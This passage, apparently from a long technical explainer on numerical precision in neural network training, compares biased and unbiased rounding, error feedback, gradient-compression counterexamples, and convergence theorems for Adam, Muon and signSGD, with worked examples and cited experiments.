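Here R bounds the size of every gradient entry, and β₂ is the fraction of the running average of squared gradients that Adam keeps at each step. Because the learning rate α is in the denominator, lowering it raises this term, but raising it increases Adam's ordinary error. Ozkara and colleagues attribute the difference between the two bounds to bias. Both are upper bounds for a simplified Adam without momentum, so the comparison is between what the proofs can guarantee, and the difference in actual training may be smaller.

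Momentum amplifies a constant error more than a random one. At each step, a momentum buffer multiplies its old contents by β and adds the new value. With β = 0.9, a constant error of size δ builds up to δ(1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 10δ, while independent errors of typical size δ that average zero build up to about 2.3δ.

These factors appear in *ECO* (2026), which presents an optimizer that trains without master weights. At very small learning rates, its error floor is proportional to 1/(1 − β)² for deterministic rounding and 1/(1 − β²) for stochastic rounding. At β = 0.9, these factors are 100 and about 5.3. The comparison assumes that both methods produce errors of similar size, and the factor of 100 is a worst case in which every deterministic error is in the same direction. Round-to-nearest errors don't necessarily all have the same direction when the weights keep changing.

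### Steps in the wrong direction

Biased rounding can also move a weight in the wrong direction. Suppose three workers have gradients of 0.4, 0.4 and −0.6 for the same weight, and each rounds its gradient to a whole number before sending it. The true average is about 0.067, so gradient descent should lower the weight. Round-to-nearest gives 0, 0 and −1, which average about −0.33, so the weight rises.

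Stochastic rounding is correct on average, but individual steps are noisy. The average of the three rounded gradients is positive in 35% of draws, zero in 43% and negative in 22%. It takes about 18 steps for the accumulated progress to become as large as the accumulated noise.

The loss determines how far the weight moves in the wrong direction. Let worker i have the loss vᵢw + w²/2, with gradient vᵢ + w, and let the three values of vᵢ be 0.4, 0.4 and −0.6. The average loss has its minimum at w = −0.067. Starting from 0, round-to-nearest pushes the weight up until it reaches 0.1. At 0.1, the gradients are 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5, which round to 1, 1 and 0, so the next step pushes the weight back down. With any small learning rate, the weight hovers around 0.1, farther from the minimum than where it started.

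Beznosikov and colleagues used losses of this form to show that some biased methods never move. Their argument covers any deterministic compressor that can turn gradients with a nonzero sum into values that sum to zero. Round-to-nearest, for example, turns gradients of 1.4 and −0.6 from two workers into 1 and −1, which cancel, although the true average is 0.4. The weight stays at its starting value of 0 for any learning rate, while the minimum is at −0.4.

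Both failures occur only when workers with different gradients round before averaging. If the three workers averaged first, 0.067 would round to 0 and the weight would stagnate instead.

### Counterexamples from gradient compression

Two published counterexamples concern compression methods cruder than rounding to a fine grid. The first is for signSGD, which replaces each gradient entry with +1 or −1 according to its sign, so a worker sends only one bit per entry. Karimireddy, Rebjock and colleagues (2019), in *Error Feedback Fixes SignSGD and other Gradient Compression Schemes*, considered the loss x/4 on the interval from −1 to 1, where the minimum is at x = −1. The batch gradient is 4 with probability 1/4 and −1 with probability 3/4, so its average is 0.25, the true gradient.

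Ordinary stochastic gradient descent lowers this loss by α/16 per step on average. SignSGD uses +1 a quarter of the time and −1 the rest, which averages −0.5, so on average the weight rises by α/2 per step and the loss by α/8. Taking signs makes the rare large gradient the same size as the frequent small ones, so it no longer outweighs them.

This compression example has a close counterpart in rounding, because round-to-nearest returns the sign in a format whose only values are −1 and 1. All of the error comes from clipping 4 to 1, so stochastic rounding in that format would fail as well. If the values are −4 and 4, nothing is clipped, but round-to-nearest turns −1 into −4 and the average gradient becomes −2, which is even worse. Stochastic rounding turns −1 into −4 with probability 5/8 and into 4 otherwise, so the average is the correct 0.25. Adding 0 to the format would fix the direction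 for round-to-nearest, because −1 would become 0 and the average would be 1, which has the right sign but is four times too large.

SignSGD would also work here with large enough batches, since the sign of the full gradient is correct. Karimireddy and colleagues therefore constructed a second example that fails even with the full gradient. The loss is ε|x₁ + x₂| + |x₁ − x₂|, with ε between 0 and 1 and a minimum at (0, 0). With ε = 0.5 and a start at (1, 1), the gradient is (1.5, −0.5) on one side of the line x₁ = x₂ and (−0.5, 1.5) on the other. The signs are (1, −1) or (−1, 1), so each step raises one coordinate and lowers the other by the same amount. The sum x₁ + x₂ stays at 2 under every learning-rate schedule, and the loss never falls below its starting value. This loss has sharp corners, but they found the same failure on a smooth least-squares problem with a batch size of one. Error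 feedback fixes signSGD by storing the discarded part of each update and adding it to the next.

The second counterexample is the three-worker problem of Beznosikov and colleagues, which involves no rounding at all. Each worker sends only the largest entry of its gradient, at full precision, and replaces the others with zero. The three losses are

⟨a, x⟩² + ¼‖x‖², ⟨b, x⟩² + ¼‖x‖² and ⟨c, x⟩² + ¼‖x‖²

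where a = (−3, 2, 2), b = (2, −3, 2) and c = (2, 2, −3). The minimum is at zero. At a starting point (t, t, t) with t > 0, the first worker's gradient is (−5.5t, 4.5t, 4.5t). The other two have the same entries in a different order, with −5.5t in the second and third positions.

The average gradient is about 1.17t in every coordinate, so an exact step would shrink the weights. But every worker sends only its −5.5t entry and drops both positive ones. The sent values average −1.83t in every coordinate, so each step multiplies the weights by 1 + 11α/6. At a learning rate of 0.1, the weights grow about 20-million-fold in 100 steps. A smaller learning rate slows the growth but cannot stop it, because the factor is above 1 for every positive α.

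Each worker discards only 57% of the squared length of its own gradient, so its error is smaller than that gradient. The problem comes from averaging, because the workers' gradients largely cancel one another while their errors all point the same way. Beznosikov and colleagues extended the example to compressors that keep several entries but fewer than half.

Round-to-nearest would not diverge on these losses from the same starting point, even on a very coarse grid. If the grid had only the values −5.5t, 0 and 5.5t, round-to-nearest would round 4.5t up to 5.5t. The average would then be 1.83t instead of 1.17t, and the weights would still shrink at any small learning rate.

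## Proofs that allow biased rounding

Unbiased rounding is sufficient for convergence but not necessary. A proof can allow biased rounding if the optimizer stores each rounding error and adds it back at the next step. This works even for very crude rounding, but it requires extra memory. A proof can also allow biased rounding without extra memory if every error is small compared with the number being rounded, but the existing guarantees require more bits than most training formats have.

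### Error feedback

Storing the error and adding it back is called error feedback. According to *A Tight Theory of Error Feedback Algorithms in Distributed Optimization* (Thomsen, Taylor and Dieuleveut, 2026), engineers used it in the 1950s to compensate for rounding in transmitted signals. Frank Seide and colleagues brought it to neural networks in 2014, training speech recognizers while sending about one bit per gradient entry.

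The algorithm keeps a stored error e with one number per weight, starting at zero. With learning rate α and batch gradient g, each step has four lines:

p = αg + e

u = Q(p)

w ← w − u

e ← p − u

The first line adds the stored error to the optimizer's update. The second rounds the sum, and the third applies the rounded update to the weights. The last line stores the rounding error.

In the earlier example of the loss w²/2, rounding gradients to the nearest whole number left the weight stuck at 0.35. With error feedback, the first step also rounds 0.35 to 0 but stores the 0.35 error. The second step rounds 0.35 + 0.35 = 0.7 to 1, so the weight moves and the stored error becomes −0.3.

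The stored error always equals the sum of the exact updates so far minus the sum of the updates applied, so rounding delays updates instead of losing them.

### The contraction condition

In place of unbiasedness, proofs for error feedback assume that rounding removes at most a fixed fraction of a vector's squared length:

‖Q(p) − p‖² ≤ (1 − δ)‖p‖² for every p, with δ between 0 and 1

In this contraction condition, a δ of 1 means no error, and a δ near 0 allows an error almost as large as the vector being quantized. For random quantizers, the condition applies to the average over the random draw. It does not restrict the direction of the error, so the error may be the same at every step.

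Keeping only the k largest of d entries satisfies the condition with δ = k/d. A scaled version of signSGD, which replaces every entry with its sign times the average absolute value of the entries, also satisfies it. *Analysis of Error Feedback in Federated Non-Convex Optimization with Biased Compression* (Li and Li, 2022) shows that the squared error of this scaled sign is ‖p‖² − ‖p‖₁²/d, where ‖p‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values. If all entries have the same size, the error is zero. If only one entry is nonzero, δ is 1/d, which is tiny for a large network. Karimireddy and colleagues measured δ while training VGG19, an image classifier, and it never fell below 0.13.

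Ordinary rounding causes much less error. Round-to-nearest in E4M3 changes a number by at most 1/17 of its size, except near zero, so δ is about 0.997. An unbiased quantizer with relative variance ω also satisfies the condition once its output is divided by 1 + ω, with δ = 1/(1 + ω).

A fixed grid has no positive δ, because a vector whose entries are all below half the grid spacing rounds to zero. Error feedback still works, because the stored error of each entry never exceeds half the spacing and the proof only requires the stored error to stay small.

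### Why the method follows gradient descent

The proof tracks the weights minus the stored error, w̃ = w − e, which researchers call the corrected iterate. After one step,

w̃′ = w′ − e′ = (w − u) − (p − u) = w − p = w̃ − αg

The rounded update u cancels, so the corrected iterate w̃ takes unrounded gradient steps, however crude or biased Q is. The only remaining error comes from computing the gradient g at w, where the network runs, instead of at w̃. By smoothness, the gradients at these two points differ by at most L‖e‖.

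Let G² be an upper limit on the average of ‖g‖². Applying the smoothness inequality to w̃ and averaging over the batch gives

E[F(w̃′)] ≤ F(w̃) − α⟨∇F(w̃), ∇F(w)⟩ + (α²L/2)G²

The inner product is at least ½‖∇F(w)‖² − ½L²‖e‖². Adding up T steps then gives

average of E‖∇F(w_t)‖² ≤ 2(F(w₀) − F_min)/(αT) + αLG² + L² × (average of E‖e_t‖²)

Without error feedback, the last term was the squared bias B², which no learning rate could reduce. The stored error, in contrast, is proportional to the learning rate. By the contraction condition, the new error is at most √(1 − δ) times as long as αg + e. If αg has typical length αG, the length of e settles at or below

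√(1 − δ)·αG / (1 − √(1 − δ)) ≤ 2√(1 − δ)·αG/δ

Squaring this gives the limit that Karimireddy and colleagues proved, and the last term in the bound becomes 4(1 − δ)α²L²G²/δ². With a learning rate proportional to 1/√T, this term falls like 1/T while the others fall like 1/√T. After roughly 1/δ² steps, compression no longer affects the rate, so they describe it as compression "for free".

On a fixed grid with a single worker, error feedback has a lower floor from rounding than stochastic rounding without memory. If the gradient grid has spacing Δ, the stored error of each of the d entries is at most αΔ/2, so the floor is α²L²dΔ²/4. This is αL times the floor of stochastic rounding, or 100 times lower if αL is 0.01.

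The argument relies on smoothness, because near a sharp corner in the loss, the gradients at w and w̃ can be very different however close together the points are. Karimireddy and colleagues also proved convergence for convex losses with such corners, but δ stays in the main term of the bound.

### The sign counterexamples with error feedback

SignSGD increased the loss x/4 because it gave a rare gradient of 4 the same weight as each frequent gradient of −1. Suppose four batches have gradients 4, −1, −1 and −1, which matches the average proportions. Their signs add up to −2, while the gradients add up to 1. The table repeats these four steps with error feedback. Its values are in units of the learning rate, and the sign of 0 counts as 0.

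| Batch gradient | Gradient plus stored error | Sign applied | New stored error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| −1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The applied signs now add up to 1, the same as the gradients. If the gradients came in random order, the stored error would not return to zero every four steps, but a large error would still shrink on average, because each applied sign removes 1 while each gradient adds an average of only 0.25.

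Plain signs would fail if the average gradient were larger than 1, because the optimizer could never apply updates as fast as they arrived. Karimireddy and colleagues avoid this by using the scaled sign. The scaled sign is exact for a single weight, so a meaningful test needs at least two, as in their counterexample with loss 0.5|x₁ + x₂| + |x₁ − x₂|. On this loss, signSGD starting from (1, 1) never reduces the sum x₁ + x₂.

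If the first gradient is (1.5, −0.5), the scaled sign step subtracts α(1, −1) from the weights and stores an error of α(0.5, 0.5), which is the component that signSGD discarded. The stored error affects the second step, and after four steps the sum x₁ + x₂ has fallen from 2 to 2 − 4α, as it would under ordinary gradient descent.

Error feedback also closed most of the accuracy gap on a real network. Karimireddy and colleagues trained ResNet-18, an image classifier, on the CIFAR-100 image set. With batches of 128, test accuracy was 2.2 points lower with scaled signs than with ordinary momentum training, and error feedback narrowed the gap to 0.9 points. With batches of 8, the gap was 36 points without feedback and 0.6 with it.

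### Master weights as stored errors

High-precision master weights work almost the same way as error feedback. Let M be the master weights and w = Q(M) the low-precision copy that the network runs on. The update is M ← M − αg, with g computed at w. This is the recursion for the corrected iterate, with M in place of w̃ and w − M as the stored error. This error needs no separate storage because the digits of M that don't fit into w contain it. On an evenly spaced grid, the two methods produce identical low-precision weights, apart from rounding ties.

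In the earlier example, a BF16 weight of 1.0 lost every update of 0.0001. With a master copy, the master weight passes the midpoint between 1.0 and 1.0078 at the 40th step, and the BF16 copy then moves to 1.0078. After that, the BF16 copy moves about once every 78 steps, which is the correct average speed.

The proof carries over too, with an error floor of L²‖w − M‖². Because M accumulates every update, the proof depends only on the size of the current rounding error, not its average, so it allows round-to-nearest. Some floor of this kind is unavoidable if the finished model must run in the short format, since its weights must lie on the grid.

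*ECO* includes a direct test on language models with 30 million to 800 million parameters. Its baseline kept 32-bit master weights and ran the forward pass in BF16. Keeping the master weights but rounding weights and activations to the nearest E4M3 value in the forward pass raised the validation loss by 0.001 to 0.005, on losses between 2.5 and 3.3. When the researchers removed the master weights and kept round-to-nearest, training diverged at every model size.

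However, master weights don't correct a biased gradient. They store the sum of the updates, so if every gradient is wrong in the same direction, the sum is wrong too.

### The costs and limits of error feedback

The stored error is one number per weight, usually in high precision. For a model with 7 billion parameters, a 32-bit error buffer takes 28 gigabytes, as much as the 32-bit master weights it might replace. When several workers round their gradients before sending them, each worker needs its own buffer.

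*ECO* avoids the buffer by hiding the error in the optimizer's momentum. If e_t is the error from the previous step and e_{t+1} the new one, the rule

m ← m + e_t/α − e_{t+1}/(αβ)

reproduces training with master weights exactly, where m is the momentum and β its decay factor. But this rule still requires e_t. In practice, consecutive errors are similar, so ECO uses e_{t+1} for both, and the buffer disappears. In the E4M3 experiments, this version with round-to-nearest no longer diverged, and it ended 0.02 to 0.07 above the loss with master weights. With stochastic rounding the gap was only 0.003 to 0.007. Exact memory makes bias harmless, but when the memory is approximate, unbiased rounding helps again.

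Error feedback also needs a quantity that persists from step to step. Each weight has a gradient at every step, so error feedback can add the rounding error from one step to the gradient at the next. The activations and the gradients passed between layers belong to one batch and never recur, so error feedback cannot correct rounding inside the forward and backward passes.

Error feedback can slow training when biased rounding would converge without it. With one worker and exact gradients, the contraction condition alone makes biased rounding converge on smooth losses. The squared bias is at most (1 − δ)‖∇F(w)‖², so each step makes at least δ times the usual guaranteed progress. *Tight analyses of first-order methods with error feedback* (Thomsen, Taylor and Dieuleveut, 2025) derives the exact worst-case rates for this setting on bowl-shaped losses. With the best learning rate for each method,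 plain biased compression was faster than error feedback at every compression level tested. The result has little bearing on neural network training, because plain compression can diverge with noisy gradients or several workers.

Whether unbiased quantizers benefit from error feedback is also disputed. Karimireddy and colleagues argue that they do. Dividing the quantizer's output by 1 + ω and adding feedback moves the factor 1 + ω from the noise term in the convergence bound to a term that decays as 1/T.

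Horváth and Richtárik (2020), in *A Better Alternative to Error Feedback for Communication-Efficient Distributed Learning*, reach the opposite conclusion when there are many workers. Without error feedback, averaging over n workers cuts the slowdown to about 1 + ω/n. With it, the best bound they knew gives a slowdown of 1 + ω for any number of workers. If 100 workers each send a random 10% of their gradient entries, suitably scaled up, ω is 9, so the slowdown is about 1.09 without error feedback and the bound with it is 10.

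Their experiments agree with this. Feedback hurt the training of two image classifiers whose gradients were stochastically rounded to three values. With random 10% selection, training without feedback converged at every learning rate they tried, but training with feedback diverged and needed a smaller rate. The two positions are compatible because a single worker with noisy gradients has no other workers' errors to cancel its own. Whether to use feedback hardly matters for 8-bit rounding, because ω is well below 1%.

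Horváth and Richtárik also show how to remove the bias instead of storing the error for later steps. A worker compresses its gradient with any biased method, then compresses the remaining error with an unbiased one and sends both. The sum is unbiased. The message is longer, but the worker doesn't need a permanent buffer. On the three-worker problem where keeping the largest entry made the weights explode, error feedback prevented this, but an unbiased random choice of one entry converged much faster than error feedback.

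Different data on different workers cause a further problem. Thomsen and colleagues (2026) give an example with two workers whose losses are μw²/2 − w and μw²/2 + w. The average loss has its minimum at 0, where the two gradients are −1 and 1. The gradients cancel, but neither is zero, so each worker keeps making compression errors there. For any fixed learning rate, they found compression errors that satisfy the contraction condition but make error feedback move the weight back and forth forever between two points on either side of the minimum. With μ = 1 and δ = 0.75, the points are ±0.026 at a learning rate of 0.1 and ±0.0025 at 0.01, so a decaying learning rate still brings the weight to the minimum.

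A newer variant called EF21 removes this cycle. Each worker keeps a running estimate of its own gradient and sends only a compressed version of the difference between the new gradient and the estimate. As the weights settle, the differences shrink to zero, and so do the compression errors. *Linearly Converging Error Compensated SGD* (Gorbunov, Kovalev and colleagues, 2020) also solves the problem, by combining error feedback for a biased compressor with a second, unbiased quantizer for gradient differences. It proves that this method reaches the exact minimum of convex losses at a constant learning rate if workers compute full gradients.

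Stored errors can also become outdated. In federated learning, many devices train a shared model on their own data, and only some take part in each round. Li and Li proved that error feedback matches the full-precision rate if all n devices take part in every round. If only m do, their bound is worse by a factor of √(n/m), or 2 when a quarter of the devices take part, because a device may add back an error from many rounds ago.

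### Small relative errors

Large language models rarely train with a separate error buffer, and many round their gradients to nearest. To explain why this works, Tang and colleagues dropped both unbiasedness and the stored error. They assume only that

|Q(x) − x| ≤ q|x|

for every number x that the computer rounds. The constant q is the largest relative error, and every extra fraction bit halves it. All the errors may point in the same direction.

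Their model of training keeps the weights in full precision and rounds a copy for the forward and backward passes. It also rounds the resulting gradients, and the optimizer states every time it stores them. Each has its own limit: q_W for the weights, q_G for the gradients, and q_M and q_V for Adam's running averages m and v.

The simplest case is ordinary gradient descent with only the gradients rounded. Under a relative limit, if the gradient comes from the full data set, the bias is at most q‖∇F(w)‖, which vanishes at the minimum. By the bias bound from the previous section, training then loses only a fraction q² of its guaranteed progress. Batch gradients do not vanish at the minimum, so the bias there can be as large as qG, and the floor is q²G².

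To keep this floor below the rest of the bound, which falls as 1/√T, q has to shrink like T^(−1/4). The number of bits must then grow with the logarithm of the training length. At 100,000 steps, T^(−1/4) is 0.056, close to E4M3's worst relative error of 0.059.

Adam is harder to analyse because it feeds rounded values back into its running averages. For smooth non-convex losses, Tang and colleagues proved that Adam's average gradient length falls like T^(−1/4), up to logarithmic factors, which matches the known rate in exact arithmetic. The theorem requires a learning rate proportional to 1/√T, a decay factor β₂ with 1 − β₂ proportional to 1/T, and

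q_G and q_M of order 1/T, and q_V and q_W of order 1/T²

The limit on rounding error is strict for the running average v because Adam rounds it again at every step. Each rounding can multiply v by as little as 1 − q_V, and these factors compound over training. Adam then divides by √v, which amplifies errors wherever v is small. The limit is strict for the weights because the error is relative to a weight's size, and the proof allows weights to grow throughout training. If the weights stay bounded, as they often do, 1/T could be enough, according to the paper.

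A second theorem covers Muon, a newer optimizer for weight matrices. Muon keeps a running average of the gradient matrix and factors it into USVᵀ, where U and V have perpendicular columns of length 1 and S contains the singular values. It then discards S and subtracts αUVᵀ from the weights. Muon doesn't amplify errors the way Adam does, because it doesn't divide by a running average of squared gradients. Its average gradient length falls like T^(−1/4) if all its relative errors are of order 1/√T.

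### How many bits the theorems need

These conditions can be turned into bits. A format's significand is its fraction plus the leading 1 that the computer does not store. With s significand bits, round-to-nearest has a relative error of at most 2^(−s), so the number of bits needed is log₂(1/q), rounded up. For a run of 100,000 steps, ignoring all constants, the theorems give these requirements:

| Rounded quantity | Order of q | Value at 100,000 steps | Significand bits |
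|---|---|---|---|
| Muon: weights, gradients, running average | 1/√T | 0.0032 | 9 |
| Adam: gradients and m | 1/T | 0.00001 | 17 |
| Adam: weights and v | 1/T² | 0.0000000001 | 34 |

BF16 has 8 significand bits, FP16 has 11 and FP32 has 24. BF16 therefore just misses the condition for Muon, though it would meet it for runs of up to about 65,000 steps. E4M3, with 4 significand bits, would meet it for only 256 steps. For Adam, BF16 is 9 bits short for the gradients and 26 bits short for v, and even FP32 has too few bits for v. Training for ten times as many steps would raise the requirement by about 2 bits for Muon, 3 for Adam's gradients and 7 for v.

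The missing constants could change these counts by several bits, but one test of the Adam theorem needs no unknown constants. Let R be the limit on the size of a gradient entry, and let ε be the small number that Adam adds under the square root to avoid dividing by zero. The theorem's limit on the average squared gradient includes a term of at least

4·d·q_G·R³ / (√ε·(1 − β₂))

Since the theorem also assumes that R is larger than √ε, this term is more than 4q_G/(1 − β₂) times dR². But a gradient with d entries of size at most R has a squared length of at most dR². With the usual β₂ of 0.999 and gradients rounded to BF16, the factor is about 16, so the guarantee is weaker than this bound, which already follows from the theorem's assumptions. Gradients would need at least 12 significand bits before the guarantee could improve on it.

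Real training tolerates much less precision than this. Ozkara and colleagues saw virtually no loss from keeping AdamW's gradients and states in BF16. Tang and colleagues trained a 26-million-parameter language model and a small image classifier with different fraction lengths. Very short fractions clearly hurt convergence, but moderate ones came close to full precision, and Muon seemed more robust than AdamW on the language model. The experiments thus support the theorems' predictions that more bits help and that Adam is more sensitive than Muon, but not that training needs as many bits as the theorems require. Tang and colleagues point out that with a fixed number of bits their theory guarantees convergence only to a neighbourhood of a solution, and they leave open why moderate precision is enough in practice.

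### Values that round to zero

The relative-error condition also fails for numbers that round to zero. If x is not zero but Q(x) is, the error is |x|, so q is 1 however many bits the rest of the format has. The Adam bound contains the logarithm of 1 − q_V, which is infinite at q_V = 1. The Muon theorem requires β(1 + q_M) to be below 1, so at q_M = 1 the momentum factor β would have to be below ½. Tang and colleagues rule this case out by assuming that no number is too small for the format, and they argue that scale factors ensure this in practice.

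This condition is reasonable for 8-bit formats. If the scale factor maps the largest entry to 448, the top of the E4M3 range, an entry rounds to zero only if it is about 459,000 times smaller. FP4's nonzero values range in size only from 0.5 to 6, so round-to-nearest turns every entry smaller than 0.25 into zero, including any entry less than 1/24 the size of the largest in its block. Stochastic rounding also violates the condition, because it sometimes rounds 0.1 up to 0.5, an error of 400%. The theorems of Tang and colleagues therefore do not cover 4-bit training with either rounding method.

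The contraction condition still covers round-to-nearest in FP4, because the condition compares the lengths of whole vectors and allows small entries to be rounded to zero. Zero is one of the FP4 values, so round-to-nearest never changes an entry by more than its own size. If the scale factor is exact, the largest entry of each block is scaled to 6 and has no rounding error. In a block of 16 entries, the largest accounts for at least 1/16 of the squared length, so δ is at least 1/16. Weight gradients rounded to nearest in FP4 therefore have a convergence guarantee with error feedback, which requires storing a high-precision number for every weight.

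## The case for accepting bias to reduce noise

Round-to-nearest can be the better choice even when unbiased rounding is available. The randomness that removes the bias makes each rounding less accurate, and some researchers argue that this noise often harms training more than the bias would. Others go further and add a bias on purpose.

### The error of a single rounding

Suppose the inputs are spread evenly between two grid points, and let q again be the fraction of the gap that an input has covered. Round-to-nearest is off by qΔ in the lower half of the gap and by (1 − q)Δ in the upper half. The two halves contribute equally, so its mean squared error is

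2Δ² ∫₀^½ q² dq = Δ²/12

Stochastic rounding has an expected squared error of q(1 − q)Δ² at each input, which averages to

Δ² ∫₀¹ (q − q²) dq = Δ²(½ − ⅓) = Δ²/6

Unbiased rounding therefore doubles the mean squared error. One extra bit halves Δ and divides the squared error by four, so this doubling is equivalent to losing half a bit of precision.

Stochastic rounding increases squared error much more, relative to round-to-nearest, for inputs near a grid point. Round-to-nearest turns 0.01Δ into 0, with a squared error of 0.0001Δ². Stochastic rounding returns Δ with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise, so its expected squared error is 0.01 × 0.99 × Δ² = 0.0099Δ², which is 99 times as large. If the inputs are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1Δ, stochastic rounding has about seven times the squared error of round-to-nearest.

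However, a smaller rounding error does not always make the result more useful. A gradient with 10,000 entries of 0.01Δ each has length Δ. Round-to-nearest returns all zeros, and training stops. Stochastic rounding returns about 100 entries of size Δ. The resulting vector is ten times too long and mostly noise, but its expected value is still the gradient.

Xia, Anthonissen and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Stochastic Rounding*, treated the balance between the two errors as something a user could choose. If a quantizer rounds up with probability P, its bias is (P − q)Δ and its variance is P(1 − P)Δ². They searched for probabilities that keep both small, within limits that the user sets. The expected squared error is the squared bias plus the variance:

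Δ²(q² + (1 − 2q)P)

This is linear in P. For q below ½ it is lowest at P = 0, which is round-to-nearest, so any randomness makes the result worse for a single use.

Averaging N independent roundings of the same number shrinks the variance but not the bias, so the best probability of rounding up becomes (2Nq − 1)/(2N − 2), or zero if that is negative. For q = 0.3 and N = 10 it is 0.28, already close to the unbiased 0.3. For q = 0.01 it stays at zero until N exceeds 50, and unbiased rounding beats round-to-nearest only when N exceeds 99.

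### Rounding with a deliberate bias

Xia and colleagues (2022) proposed two schemes that give up unbiasedness to preserve small updates. The first, SR_ε, adds a constant ε between 0 and 1 to the probability of rounding away from zero. A positive number rounds up with probability q + ε, and a negative one rounds down with probability 1 − q + ε, both capped at 1. Below the cap, the bias is εΔ away from zero.

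They apply this rule to αg, the learning rate times the gradient. Rounding away from zero makes the update longer without changing its sign, so the bias points downhill as long as the computed gradient has the right sign.

SR_ε does not work for the subtraction w − αg, because rounding a positive weight away from zero raises it even when the gradient is positive and the weight should fall. The second scheme, signed-SR_ε, therefore takes the gradient as an extra input and adds ε to the probability of rounding in the direction opposite to the gradient's sign. Fixed-point subtraction is exact, so SR_ε is enough there.

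If a BF16 weight of 1.0 should rise by 0.0001, stochastic rounding moves it to 1.0078 about once in 78 steps. Signed-SR_ε with ε = 0.1 does so with 11% probability, so on average the weight rises about nine times as fast as in exact arithmetic.

These schemes offer speed but do not reduce noise. At q = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the expected squared error of SR_ε is 0.108Δ², about 11 times that of stochastic rounding.

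### The claimed faster rate

Xia, Hochstenbach and Massei (2023), in *On the Convergence of the Gradient Descent Method with Stochastic Fixed-point Rounding*, analysed SR_ε for losses that satisfy the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition:

2μ(F(w) − F_min) ≤ ‖∇F(w)‖², for some μ > 0

Under this condition, the gradient can be zero only where the loss is at its minimum, and the slope must be steep wherever the loss is high. The loss does not have to be convex. In exact arithmetic, a gradient step with α ≤ 1/L lowers the loss by at least (α/2)‖∇F(w)‖², so each step multiplies the remaining gap F(w) − F_min by at most 1 − αμ.

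Xia and co-authors proved that stochastic rounding keeps this factor, on average and up to small terms, while every update is at least one grid step long. If SR_ε rounds the product αg instead, the factor becomes

1 − (α + τ)μ, with 0 < τ ≤ 2αε

The bias thus acts like an increase in the learning rate, by a factor of at most 1 + 2ε.

The comparison holds at equal learning rates, and the theorem requires α < 1/(4L). Since ε is below 1, α + τ is always less than 3/(4L), so the guarantee is always weaker than that of exact gradient descent at α = 1/L. For example, suppose μ/L = 0.01, ε = 0.4 and α is at its limit of 1/(4L). Shrinking the gap tenfold then takes about 920 steps under the bound for stochastic rounding and at least 510 under the bound for SR_ε, compared with 229 for exact gradient descent at α = 1/L.

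The gain can also be much smaller than the limit on τ suggests. τ is set by the smallest contribution of any gradient entry at any step, so a single entry that stays near zero makes τ almost zero.

When updates are shorter than a grid step, the analysis requires every nonzero gradient entry to be at least LΔ/2. It also assumes throughout that the rounding error in each computed gradient entry is no larger than the entry itself, so the guarantee stops holding before training reaches the minimum.

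In the 2022 analysis, which covers convex losses in floating point, the gain is similar but smaller when updates are large enough not to stagnate. With ε = 0.4, the bias is equivalent to at most a 20% larger learning rate in E5M2 and a 0.6% larger one in BF16. Xia and colleagues acknowledged that their theorem gives the signed scheme no significant advantage over stochastic rounding when round-to-nearest stagnates.

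### What the experiments measured

The speed-ups in their experiments were much larger than these bounds. The table gives the training time needed to reach the same result.

| Problem | Result reached | 32-bit arithmetic | Biased rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosenbrock function (two variables, a curved valley) | Loss of 0.31 | 400 steps | 64 steps (ε = 0.4) |
| Logistic regression on ten handwritten digits | Test error of 0.086 | 150 epochs | 82 epochs (ε = 0.1) |
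| Four-layer network on the same digits | Test error of about 0.06 | 400 steps | About 150 steps |

The logistic regression ran in an 8-bit floating-point format. The other two problems used fixed-point numbers with 6 or 8 fraction bits for the product αg and more precise arithmetic elsewhere. Round-to-nearest stagnated on all three, and stochastic rounding closely followed the 32-bit runs.

A larger learning rate does not fully explain the gain. In another comparison on the logistic regression, Xia and colleagues gave the 32-bit run a learning rate of 1.25, above which it oscillated badly. With a learning rate of 1, Signed-SR_ε took 84 epochs to match the final error that the 32-bit run reached after 150.

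The better explanation is that biased rounding turns gradient descent into a different optimizer. The extra movement εΔ depends on the gradient's sign but not its size, as in signSGD. In floating point, Δ also grows with the weight, so larger weights take larger steps. Xia and colleagues describe the fixed-point version as a mixture of gradient descent and sign descent, and the floating-point version as gradient descent with a separate step length for each weight.

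Accepting bias suits problems whose weights start far from the minimum. In a BF16 test with 1,000 variables, the starting values ran from 1 to 1,000 and every variable had its minimum at 0.0625. BF16 values between 512 and 1,024 are 4 apart, so the bias from signed-SR_ε with ε = 0.4 could add 1.6 to each step in that range. After 4,000 steps, the relative distance from the minimum was 0.12 with signed-SR_ε and 1.50 with stochastic rounding.

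Another test, on telling the digits 3 and 8 apart, varied the learning rate. With ε = 0.6, training speed hardly changed when the rate fell from 0.1 to 0.004, whereas training with stochastic rounding almost stopped at 0.004. The grid step was 1/64, so the bias alone moved each weight by up to 0.009 per training step whatever the learning rate. Lowering the learning rate would therefore not let training settle. Large values of ε caused oscillations near the minimum, and the four-layer network ended with a slightly lower error at ε = 0.2 than at 0.4.

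No experiment compared biased rounding with Adam or sign descent in 32-bit arithmetic. The speed-up may therefore be available without any rounding.

### Unknown descent directions

The schemes require the downhill direction for each weight. The sign of each entry in the full-data gradient gives this direction, apart from errors in computing it. A batch gradient may have the wrong sign more often than the right one. In the counterexample for signSGD, the gradient is 4 a quarter of the time and −1 otherwise, so the weight should fall by α/4 per step on average. But the bias moves the weight down by εΔ in a quarter of the steps and up by εΔ in the rest, which adds an average rise of εΔ/2 per step. If εΔ is more than α/2, the weight rises on average.

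With Δ = 1/64 and ε = 0.1, this happens at any learning rate below about 0.003. Lowering the learning rate makes the problem worse, because the useful part of the step shrinks but the bias does not. In this example, stochastic rounding gives the correct average at every learning rate.

No such direction is available inside the forward and backward passes. Whether a slightly larger activation would lower the loss depends on later layers, which the computer has not yet evaluated. In their 2023 theory, Xia and colleagues assume ordinary stochastic rounding for computing the gradient, because they could not guarantee that SR_ε would preserve the gradient's sign. Some of the 2022 experiments also used SR_ε for the gradient, including the run that took 84 epochs. Their theory covers full-data gradient descent, and their largest test was a small fully connected network, so the results provide little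 evidence about large language models trained with Adam on noisy batches.

### Stochastic rounding in MuonQ

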